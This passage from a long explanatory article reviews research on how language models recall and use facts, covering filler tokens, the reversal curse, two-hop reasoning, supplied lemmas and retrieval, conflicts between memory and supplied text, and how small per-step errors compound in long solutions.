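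The researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original, and had the model answer after this filler. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model got 20.6 per cent of the answers right without reasoning and 26.2 per cent with the filler. On EntityQuestions, its score rose from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain does not come merely from switching to reasoning mode. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, and apparently the model can use this even when the text is meaningless. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and declined beyond 4,000.

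In a second experiment, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its original chain of thought, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the remaining facts in place of the reasoning. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, it was wrong when it answered immediately but right when it was first given a list of the first nine. On EntityQuestions, the facts alone matched the results of full reasoning with far less text.

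Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to related facts, based on results over many attempts. On a single attempt, however, filler alone provides most of the gain. The model's own chain of thought raises its score on SimpleQA-Verified by 7.3 points to 27.9 per cent, and filler provides 5.6 of those points. On EntityQuestions, filler provides 9.7 of the 11.2 points gained. Related facts seem to matter more for reaching answers that the model would otherwise almost never give.

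The ability to use filler seems to be recent. Ryan Greenblatt reports in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) that earlier tests on models released before 2024 found no benefit. But when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought, filler such as a string of numbers raised its score from 45 to 51 per cent. Part of the benefit of written steps evidently does not depend on their content, though this does not settle whether the steps cause the answer.

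### False facts along the way

If related facts help a model recall an answer, false ones might mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues had a model with web search check every fact in 100 chains of thought per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 per cent of the chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4 per cent of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent.

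Much of this difference comes from the questions. When a subject is obscure, a model is more likely both to state false facts and to get the answer wrong, even if neither error causes the other. The researchers therefore compared chains of thought with and without false facts for the same question, using only questions that had at least ten of each. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its success rate without them and fitted a line, which had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the line passes through zero, a model that answers a question correctly 50 per cent of the time without false facts would answer it correctly 42 or 43 per cent of the time with them.

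Even this may be too large. Some groups have as few as ten chains, so their measured success rates are noisy. Noise in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line, so the slope could be somewhat below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The comparison also can't show whether the false fact misled the model or the model had already gone wrong for another reason.

Selecting better chains of thought gave a modest gain. Gekhman and colleagues calculated what accuracy would be if the model kept only chains that mention facts, and then only those whose facts are all correct:

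| Chains of thought kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that mention facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that mention only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Checking that the facts are correct accounts for only 1.1 and 1.4 points of the improvement. It also requires a checker with web search, which could often look up the answer itself.

A false fact probably does more damage in a proof than in a trivia question. A model that is wrong about the ninth king of Nepal may still name the tenth correctly, because one fact does not depend on the other. But in the failed attempts at Martin Hairer's problem, the wrong answer followed directly from the false equivalence.

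### How a model looks up a fact

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it produces its output. A language model is a stack of layers. It holds a long list of numbers for each token in the text, and each layer adjusts these lists. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) likens each list to a set of sliders that represent properties of the token. Within a layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens. Another, the feed-forward network, works on one token at a time and supplies much of the factual content.

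According to earlier research, a model completes a sentence such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in three stages. Early attention layers first gather the parts of the name at its last token. Feed-forward networks then add what the model has learned about Merkel, including her language. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt picks out the property needed to complete the sentence, and the model writes "German".

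Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined the second stage in two models with 8 billion weights each. They found the earliest layer after which the model needed no further work on the name. Then they ran the model on the same sentence with Bill Gates's name instead of Merkel's, and used the numbers it computed for his name to replace hers in some of the earlier layers. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name, but a switch to "English" meant it needed at least one of them.

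Hochman and colleagues found that recalling most facts required several layers, often with unneeded layers in between, and that the necessary work was usually finished by the early or middle layers. For most facts they also found a second set of layers that could produce the answer, deeper in the model and with more steps. No single layer holds the fact that Merkel's mother tongue is German. Comparing a stored fact to an item on a shelf is therefore only roughly right, because storing a fact and retrieving it are parts of the same computation. One wording or context may trigger that computation when another doesn't, which fits WikiProfile's results. However, Hochman and colleagues studied successful recall and did not test why recall fails.

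### Reversed questions

In the three-stage account, the lookup starts from the name in the question. This helps to explain the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails when the question starts from B. Training on a sentence about Love and Money that ends in Paterson's name teaches the model to get from the band to the bassist, but doesn't train it to start from Paterson.

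*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. The model's learned associations form a matrix, with one block for links from A to B and another for links from B to A. Training on facts stated from A to B fills the first block and leaves the second at zero. The correct answer to a reverse question then gets the same score as every wrong one, so the model can only guess.

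Large models do better than this, partly because their training text often gives the same fact in both orders. In a controlled experiment with invented facts, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. The paper attributes the failure to the order of the training text, since the models had learned that one relation was the inverse of another.

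WikiProfile provides further evidence that a reverse link may exist even when the model cannot use it to produce an answer. In Calderon and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Asked which band a bassist played in, a model may pick Love and Money from a list but be unable to name it without one. A list also makes the task easier in other ways, such as letting the model check each band's bassist, which is the direction it learned. A chain of thought can similarly produce candidates to check, and it reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

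### Questions that combine two facts

Some questions require a model to look up one fact and use the result to look up another. For example, answering "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" requires knowing that Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. A model using a chain of thought can write down 86 and start the second lookup from there, but otherwise it has to do both lookups within its layers before it writes its first word.

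Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts to see why models fail to combine two facts they know. The model learned every fact individually, but its training included two-fact questions built from only some of them. It eventually learned to answer new two-fact questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

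The lower layers correctly found the intermediate result, so the failure was in the upper layers. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up those facts themselves, which they must do when the fact comes second in a two-fact question. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, in effect running the same layers twice, the model could answer all types of two-fact question.

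Larger models trained on ordinary text have similar trouble. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model answered questions about single birth years with at least 99 per cent accuracy when no other text came first. On the simplest questions that required two facts, only the models with 8 billion weights reached about 50 per cent, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. A survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), describes the same failure in the older Llama 2 models, which reliably recalled the intermediate result but often did not use it. Invented facts may make the problem look worse than it is. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models could not combine two invented facts learned in later training but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

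The strongest models have become much better at combining facts without a chain of thought. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt tested this with real facts. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 per cent of the two-fact questions, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 per cent of them and 34 per cent of the three-fact questions. Filler text raised Gemini's two-fact score from 46 to 60 per cent. Greenblatt could not fully switch off Gemini's reasoning and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is still a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its scores. No model did much better than chance on questions that combined four facts.

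### From names and dates to theorems

These experiments test facts such as birth dates, which are either right or wrong, while the recall errors in exam solutions and research proofs involve theorems and methods. A model may recall a theorem's conclusion but not the conditions under which it holds. The false equivalence in Hairer's problem may be an error of this kind.

Theorems can also be harder to recall than trivia because an exam problem doesn't name the method it requires, whereas a question about Love and Money names the band and so gives the lookup somewhere to start. When GPT-4 wrote that no general method existed for a differential equation, it faced something closer to a reverse question. Textbooks usually introduce a method and then apply it to examples, but a solver starts from the example and has to find the method. If the reversal curse extends to methods, a model could explain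 a substitution correctly when asked about it by name and still fail to use it when a problem requires it. The experiments on names and dates do not test this analogy.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, tested models on theorems, but only on their names. They asked each model 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems, checked the names against reference works and counted the distinct ones. GPT-4o named 702. The researchers used the number of theorems that came up only a few times to estimate that it would name 1,189 if asked far more often, much as ecologists estimate the number of unseen species. The method shows that a model can know theorems it rarely mentions, but it is a poor measure of total knowledge. The older GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 120, which more likely reflects how varied their lists were than how much mathematics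 they had learned. Naming a theorem also doesn't show that the model can state it correctly.

Other mathematical tests do not isolate recall. *MathlibLemma* (2026) asks models to prove 4,028 small results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, without looking anything up. The paper says this "conflates reasoning with recall", since a model can fail by forgetting a result or by being unable to construct the proof. *TheoremGraph* (2026) asks models to identify the theorem that a passage cites, but they can use search, so they can succeed without remembering it.

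There is some evidence that mathematics and trivia make different demands on models. Ma and Hewitt found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall of facts, by 1.1 and 1.3 per cent for one model on two sets of questions. It did not help on the MATH problems. They suggest that reinforcement learning had already taught the models to reason well in mathematics but not to search their memory for facts. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed different internal patterns in tasks that mainly require knowledge and tasks that mainly require reasoning, though they do not claim that the patterns cause the difference in performance. The WikiProfile percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a model has learned a theorem that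 it fails to use.

Researchers can give a model the result it needs and see whether it then succeeds, without first determining whether the model had stored that result. In *TheoremBench* (2026), supplying the premises raised one theorem-proving model's success rate from 5.3 to 26.3 per cent but left another's at 3.5 per cent, so a missing fact is not always the cause of failure.

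## Experiments that supply the facts, by hand or by retrieval

Putting the facts a model needs in its input tests whether its errors come only from failed recall. Researchers have tried this with competition problems, research proofs, invented legal codes and ordinary questions about documents. Any errors that remain must have another cause. The model may have ignored the facts, applied them wrongly or made a mistake in the algebra.

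The gains from hand-picked facts in such tests are probably larger than a model would get from searching a library, because someone has to choose the facts, usually by reading a finished solution, and the choice is itself a clue. A student who gets the three equilibrium rules along with the stick problem learns that the problem is about equilibrium. With only a physics textbook, the student would have to find those rules among thousands of others.

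### Concepts and hints for competition problems

In *CHAMP*, Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) tested ten models on 270 problems from a classic book for school mathematics competitions. They wrote out two kinds of help: concepts, which are general facts such as x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y), and hints, which are tricks for one particular problem.

In one problem, the solver must find the smallest value of √((a + c)(b + d)) − √(ab) − √(cd) − 1 when no variable is negative. The concepts include the rule that x + y ≥ 2√(xy). The hint is to compare √((a + c)(b + d)) with √(ab) + √(cd) by squaring both, a step that a solver who knows the rule might not think of. The squares differ by ad + bc − 2√(abcd), which by the rule is never negative, so the smallest value is −1.

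The percentages of correct final answers for four of the models were:

| Model | Problem alone | With concepts | With hints | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.1 | 57.0 | 62.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 51.9 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.8 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 20.4 | 18.1 | 19.3 |

Listing the concepts changed no model's score by more than about 2 points, because most of the concepts are school algebra, which the models had almost certainly learned. Hints raised the scores of the four strongest models by about 10 points on average but helped the others much less. When Mao and colleagues replaced each concept with a random one from the same branch of mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 58.1 to 51.9 per cent.

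Final answers are a crude measure, since always guessing the most common answer of each type would score 33 per cent. Mao and colleagues therefore read four models' full solutions, covering a quarter of the problems for each model. When given both concepts and hints, GPT-4 Turbo doubled its share of fully correct solutions from 22.4 to 44.8 per cent. GPT-4's share rose from 17.6 to 33.8 per cent, although it got slightly fewer final answers right. The help evidently improved the models' reasoning a good deal more than the final-answer scores show, but more than half of GPT-4 Turbo's solutions still contained an error.

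### Lemmas for research proofs

Supplied facts should help more when the model is unlikely to know them. In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) collected 34 proof tasks from 11 robotics papers. Each task describes a method for planning a robot's route. The model has to find a number α and prove that the route costs at most α times as much as the best possible one.

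The researchers illustrate the task with a textbook case, Christofides' method for a round trip through a set of points. Call the cost of the best trip OPT. The proof needs three lemmas:

1. The cheapest network that connects all the points costs at most OPT, because removing one link from the best trip leaves such a network.
2. Some points in that network have an odd number of links. Joining these points in pairs as cheaply as possible costs at most OPT/2.
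3. The two sets of links together allow a round trip. Skipping points already visited does not make it longer, provided that a direct route is never longer than a detour.

The total is at most OPT + OPT/2, so α is 3/2. The lemmas give a model most of the proof, but it still has to identify the condition in the third lemma.

Yang and colleagues took the lemmas for each task from the published proof. Giving the models these lemmas raised the number of tasks solved, out of 34, from 9 to 11 for GPT 5.2, from 5 to 10 for Grok 4.1, from 4 to 12 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 3 to 15 for Qwen3.5. Qwen went from last place to first, which suggests that missing knowledge had held it back more than weak reasoning had. Every model still failed more than half of the tasks, even under a lenient pass mark that allowed proofs with repairable gaps. GPT 5.2 graded the proofs with access to the published one, and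 the researchers checked the quality of its judgments.

Yang and colleagues' counts support their claim that the lemmas dramatically reduced hallucinations, but not their claim that they also dramatically reduced logical errors. They count inserted assumptions, answers to a different problem and neglect of stated constraints as hallucinations. With the lemmas, hallucinations fell from 216 to 154, and from 244 to 162 in a second set of runs where the prompt also contained a general template for reasoning. Logical errors fell from 272 to 230 without the template but rose from 239 to 255 with it.

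Even the fall in logical errors from 272 to 230 may only reflect the smaller number of failed proofs. The researchers say they analyzed unsuccessful proofs, and the four models together failed 115 times without lemmas and 88 times with them. On that reading, a failed proof had about 2.4 logical errors on average without the lemmas and 2.6 with them, so the lemmas turned some failures into successes but did not make the remaining failures more logical.

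The models often used a supplied lemma without checking its conditions. In one case, a model wrongly took a proposition to guarantee that every segment of the robot's route covers a minimum number of new cells, and then added up the segments. Yoshida and colleagues found the same application error 77 times in Llama-3.3's wrong answers, but here the correct statement was in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues also removed the names of all the problems and algorithms, because they noticed that a famous name could prompt a model to produce a fluent proof from memory. A name evidently cues a model to recall a whole argument as well as a single fact, such as who plays bass in a band.

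### Learning new rules from the input

A harder test is to supply facts that the model cannot have learned. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks based on 500 long texts. Experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country. They altered some existing material and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. Each text contains everything needed for its tasks. Without the texts, a model solved under 1 per cent of the tasks, so the knowledge it had from training was almost useless.

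Given the texts, ten reasoning models from 2025 solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. These figures understate how much the models got right, because a solution has to meet every one of a task's roughly 17 criteria. A model that met each criterion 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 24 per cent of such tasks.

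Dou and colleagues then sorted the failures by cause. Depending on the model, 60.0 to 66.0 per cent of failed solutions misused something in the text, and 55.3 to 66.3 per cent ignored something in it. At least a third broke a formatting instruction. One solution can fail in several ways, so the categories overlap. Models with higher scores tended to ignore less of the text, but they misused it about as often as the others. GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate of ignored material, while Claude Opus 4.5, which ranked second overall, had the highest rate of misuse.

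In one task, a user wants a drone to deliver hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to call a function that skips the safety checks. The drone's manual, which is in the input, lists no such function. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it and offered an alternative, but the alternative left out the airspace request that the manual requires and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The model met two of the task's four criteria.

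Switching GPT-5.1 from low to high reasoning effort raised its score only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. All the models did worse on longer inputs, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 points between the shortest and the longest. Tasks that required a model to work out a rule from data were harder than tasks that stated the rule. None of the models is current, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in December 2026.

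### Checking each step against the supplied text

GRACE judges each step of a solution for faithfulness to the context, while CL-bench judges the solution as a whole. Pham and colleagues gave ten models questions with reference passages and told them to reason step by step, cite a passage for each step and add no outside information. Eight were fairly small open models with 7 to 35 billion weights, and the other two were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

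Two of the four question sets require the model to connect facts from several Wikipedia passages. The other two come from logic exams, where the model reasons about one short passage. The researchers filtered out the many exam questions that ask what new fact would weaken an argument, because no passage can settle them. The models wrote 160,000 chains of thought, with more than 640,000 steps in total.

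To find out what kinds of error occur, Pham and colleagues had a model criticize a large sample of steps in its own words. It flagged more than 30,000 of them as unfaithful. A program grouped similar criticisms into 138 clusters, and the researchers merged these into eight categories. When they repeated the process with a model from another company, they arrived at the same eight. Each has an example from the benchmark:

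| Category | What the text says | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| *In logic passages* | | |
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence legislation. | An inability to unite is necessary for influence. |
| Wrong reading of the argument | An alliance fought against Napoleon. | Napoleon was part of the alliance. |
| Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada or the UK. | Berto goes to Canada. |
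| Overreaching claim | Almost all advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas. | Every advance does. |
| *In multi-document questions* | | |
| Unsupported claim | Nothing about where the film director Mario Bava died. | He died in Rome, since a passage mentions an embassy there. |
| Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino. | The Russians won it. |
| Confusion | Finland and the Netherlands have different words for a type of college. | Both countries use the Dutch word. |
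| Neglected evidence | A date for the Circus Maximus. | The references give no date. |

Three models then labelled every step using these categories. All three agreed on whether a step was faithful in 79.2 per cent of cases. For the test set, Pham and colleagues chose 437 chains of thought on which the models had disagreed. Four people, working in two pairs, labelled the 2,044 steps. Two people labelled each step independently, and a fifth annotator settled disagreements within the pairs. Agreement between the people was high, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

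On the multi-document questions, 44.0 per cent of steps in one set and 49.0 per cent in the other were unfaithful, compared with 29.4 and 30.8 per cent in the two sets of logic questions. One likely reason is that the multi-document inputs had a median of 1,562 words and the logic passages only 128, so models had far more text in which to lose track of facts or mix them up. Unsupported claims made up 46.2 per cent of the errors on multi-document questions. The three larger open models had an average error rate of 23.8 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for the five smaller ones.

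These are not error rates for ordinary use, because the selection favoured chains of thought with steps that are hard to judge and left out those that were easy for all three models to label. Steps from typical chains could be faithful much more often. The comparison between question sets is less vulnerable to this bias, but the selection may have affected each set differently.

Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5 per cent still reached the correct answer. In one example, the question asked for the main airport of the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. The model wrote that the team's home, Bromma, is a district of Stockholm, and it correctly named Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The statement about Bromma is true, but none of the reference passages contains it. The model supplied it from memory, despite the instruction not to.

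In another case, the model corrected itself. The passage defines fraud as selling an item one knows to be defective while calling it sound. A man sold a bicycle whose condition he knew very little about. The model wrote that this fitted the definition, then wrote in the next step that he had not known about the defect. Pham and colleagues also tried to reduce such unfaithful steps through training.

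### Fetching the facts automatically

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents and places them in the model's input, since in real use nobody picks out the right passages beforehand. A common version cuts a collection of documents into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It also turns the user's question into a list, finds the passages whose lists are closest to it, and puts them in front of the question. Older systems match keywords instead.

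A reasoning model can also search partway through its chain of thought. It writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. This suits questions that combine two facts, because the model can look up the age at which Tesla died before it looks up the element. But the model chooses what to search for, and it is unlikely to look up an unsupported premise that it treats as a standard result, as happened in the failed proofs for Martin Hairer's question.

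Either method can fail when the search returns the wrong document. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, measured how much this matters. They generated 1,000 questions from sentences in recent Wikipedia articles. The documents to find were the web pages that those articles cite. For each question, a search program put five documents in the model's input.

Retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy on questions about a single fact from 39.4 to 83.5 per cent. It raised Llama 4 Scout's from 7.7 to 73.5 per cent, which narrowed the gap between the two models from about 32 points to 10. Keyword search scored 75.6 out of 100 for ranking the needed documents near the top when they were in English, but 13.4 when they were in another language.

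Do and colleagues also separated the questions by whether the search had found every needed document:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all documents found | 82.7% | 15.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5, at least one missing | 55.4% | 18.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, all documents found | 70.2% | 25.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, at least one missing | 33.3% | 36.6% | 30.1% |

When a document was missing, GPT-5 was still right more than half the time. It declined to answer far more often, while its share of wrong answers rose by less than 3 points. It is more surprising that 15.5 per cent of its answers were wrong when it had all the documents, but some of these errors apparently come from the benchmark's false-premise questions, such as one about which formation in Peru contains the fossils of a certain species. Even with retrieval, GPT-5 got only 50.5 per cent of these questions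 right, and the older GPT-4.1 only 2.8 per cent. The table seems to include them, because GPT-4.1 did better on ordinary questions overall than it did in the table, either with all the documents or with one missing.

Do and colleagues conclude that better search would improve these systems more efficiently than better models would. That is reasonable for their questions, which have short answers that a document usually states. The conclusion does not apply to CL-bench, where every model had the right text and most solutions still failed. Do and colleagues also tested a simple research system with one round of search, so its error rates may differ from those of a commercial product.

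Agents that work over long periods have a similar problem with their own notes. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, tested systems that summarize an agent's past conversations, store the summaries and fetch them later. One test text states that a character draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation. A summary that mentions the maps but omits the condition will lead the model to a wrong answer, however well it reads the summary. A summary of a theorem can omit a hypothesis in the same way. When the system fetched an intact note, the model seldom misused it, but answering the test questions was far simpler than writing a proof.

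### Staying within a document

A longer answer can depart from its source in more places. FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) tests whether models stay faithful to a source in such answers. A model receives a document and a request, such as to find certain facts or summarize a section, and has to write a full answer that the document entirely supports. Three models from different companies judge the answer, to reduce the risk that a judge favours answers from its own model family.

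*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) contains a second version with improved judges, along with separate tests of parametric knowledge and of answering with a search tool. Scores for some of the models in December 2025 were:

| Model | Staying within a document | Parametric knowledge | Using search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
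| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 64.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

Each column uses different questions, so a model's scores can't be compared across columns. Models can be compared within a column, and their order changes a great deal from one column to another. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessor on parametric knowledge and search but slightly worse at staying within a document. The reasoning model o3 scored below GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, in the first column and above it in the other two. Knowing more facts or reasoning for longer does not by itself make a model keep to the facts it is given.

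*The FACTS Leaderboard* scores whole answers, so a score of 69 does not mean that 31 per cent of a model's claims were unsupported. One unsupported claim can make an otherwise faithful answer fail, and an answer that stays within the document can still fail for not addressing the request. Google built the test and its own models did well on it, although Google used outside judges. The scores are a year old, and the newest models may do better.

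### When memory and the document disagree

A model's parametric knowledge can help it read a document, but it can also interfere. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. The supplied text may contradict what the model has learned, two supplied texts may contradict each other, or the model's knowledge may be inconsistent, so that different wordings of a question produce different answers. Pham and colleagues' example about Bromma involves no conflict, since the model only filled a gap. The risk is greater when the document contradicts what the model has learned.

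Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether models follow a passage that contradicts their training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept to their trained answer about 47 per cent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues wrote fluent false passages, and models followed them about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the passages, arguing that if only the name changes, the rest of the text still fits the original and makes the new name implausible.

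Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, then tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. Each question came with a sentence that stated a wrong answer as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. When the conversation included the model's own earlier answer, followed by the false sentence presented as a new source, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent.

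In this second condition, the models followed the false sentence less often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6 per cent of the time for the most obscure third of the subjects and 53.8 per cent for the most famous third. Part of this difference may be ignorance, since a model that never learned who directed an obscure film has no answer of its own to give. The instruction mattered even more. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

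These results are mostly encouraging for anyone who wants to hold a model to a set of facts, because a current model will usually accept a plain statement in its input over its own memory. But it accepts false statements just as readily, so a search program that fetches an unreliable page will pass the error on to the model. A chain of thought may also change how often the model favors its input over its memory, if it writes down its remembered answer before turning to the document. Showing a model its earlier answer had roughly that effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, but he did not test it with a chain of thought.

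It is hard to control whether a model relies on its memory or on the document by adjusting its internal components. Researchers had identified attention components that seemed to favour memory and others that seemed to favour the document, which suggested that strengthening the second kind would make a model keep to its sources. But *Memory vs. Context?* reports that later work found the same component can switch roles when the conflict between memory and document changes slightly, so adjusting one does not reliably steer the model.

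Memory also affects reasoning when a document contains no conflict. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each text, replacing the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. The replacements followed rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if 14 casualties consisted of 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

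A model that relied only on the text would do equally well on both versions. All nine models in the test did worse on the invented version when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7 points on such questions. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for a small model on questions that needed inference without calculation. But when the models went wrong, they rarely gave the answer from the real article, so they had not simply ignored the new text and answered from memory.

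Tighidet and colleagues take this to mean that familiar content makes reasoning easier in some less direct way. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that a model that reasons badly can still get the right answer from memory when the article is real, but not when it is invented. The drop in score would then reflect how much memory had hidden weak reasoning, and the models' true ability to reason from supplied facts would be closer to the lower score.

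### How much work the fact leaves

How much supplied facts help seems to depend on what a model still has to do with them. In Do and colleagues' questions, the fact is nearly the whole answer, and retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy on single facts by 44 points. The robotics lemmas come from the middle of a proof, and the best result with them was 15 out of 34 tasks. On school competition problems, the general facts alone barely helped models that already knew them. These experiments used different models and pass marks, so comparing them shows only a rough tendency.

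Retrieval therefore helps a lot when a model is missing a date, but only partly when it is missing a theorem, because the model still has to check that the theorem's conditions hold. It can do little about execution errors such as GPT-4's mistake in squaring 2 − 4y², because the model had almost certainly learned the rule already.

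## Why easy steps fail in long solutions

GPT-4 could probably square 2 − 4y² correctly on most attempts. That is not reliable enough for a solution with a hundred such steps, because one wrong line can make everything after it wrong.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p whatever happened before, and it never repairs a mistake. The probabilities multiply, so the whole solution is right with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 100-step solution has no errors with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

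In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps a chain can have before its chance of success falls to s. The answer is ln s / ln p, where p is the accuracy of each step. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would barely show in a test of single steps, allows a chain ten times as long.

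Correcting errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If a checker finds and fixes 90 per cent of the mistakes, the error rate per step drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Another method is to write each step three times and take the majority answer. In the worst case, all wrong tries agree, so two of them outvote a right one. The step is then right only if at least two tries are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 0.9997 when p, the chance that a single try is right, is 0.99.

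| Method | Accuracy per step | Chance that 100 steps are flawless |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| One try, with 90 per cent of errors caught and fixed | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Majority of three independent tries | 0.9997 | 0.97 |

### What the formula leaves out

The share of flawless attempts depends on how errors are spread across attempts, as well as on average accuracy per step. When each attempt has 100 steps and average accuracy is 99 per cent, no attempt is flawless if every one contains exactly one error, but 99 per cent are flawless if one attempt in a hundred is wrong at every step and the rest are perfect.

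Voting does little when the tries share a misconception. Suppose 99 of the steps are as before, but the model gets the remaining one right only 10 per cent of the time because it has learned a false version of a theorem. A majority of three gets that step right 2.8 per cent of the time. Voting on every step then lowers the chance of a flawless chain from 3.7 to 2.7 per cent, despite the gains on the other 99. The false equivalence in some attempts at Martin Hairer's question may be such a step.

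A checker's success rate may also fall with length. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to find errors in records of other models using tools. On the longest quarter of the records, they were 11 to 22 points less accurate at locating the first error.

In another respect the formula is too pessimistic, because models can go back and repair mistakes. If each page has 20 steps, the 199-page paper on the zeta function in OpenAI's October release has about 4,000. With 99 per cent accuracy and no repairs, it would contain about 40 errors, yet its theorem has passed a computer check. Either the model makes far fewer errors or something catches most of them, although a wrong sign still got through in three other manuscripts from the same release.

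Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, tested the assumption of independence on the shortest possible chain, which is two problems long. They joined 1,200 pairs of school problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many of 27 unicorns are female and in Scotland, given that a third are in Scotland and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, is then used as the size of Peter's locker in a problem about three lockers.

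If the two problems were independent, a model's accuracy on the pairs would be the product of its accuracies on each problem alone. GPT-4o fell only 1.1 points short of that product, but GPT-4o mini fell 14.2 points short and the small Gemma 2 9B fell 37.3. Some models did worse on the first problem when a second one followed, although the first does not depend on the second. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to distraction by the extra text and poor reasoning on the second problem. These models are old, but the result shows that pⁿ can overestimate a weak model's accuracy even when n is 2.

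### Good plans and bad execution

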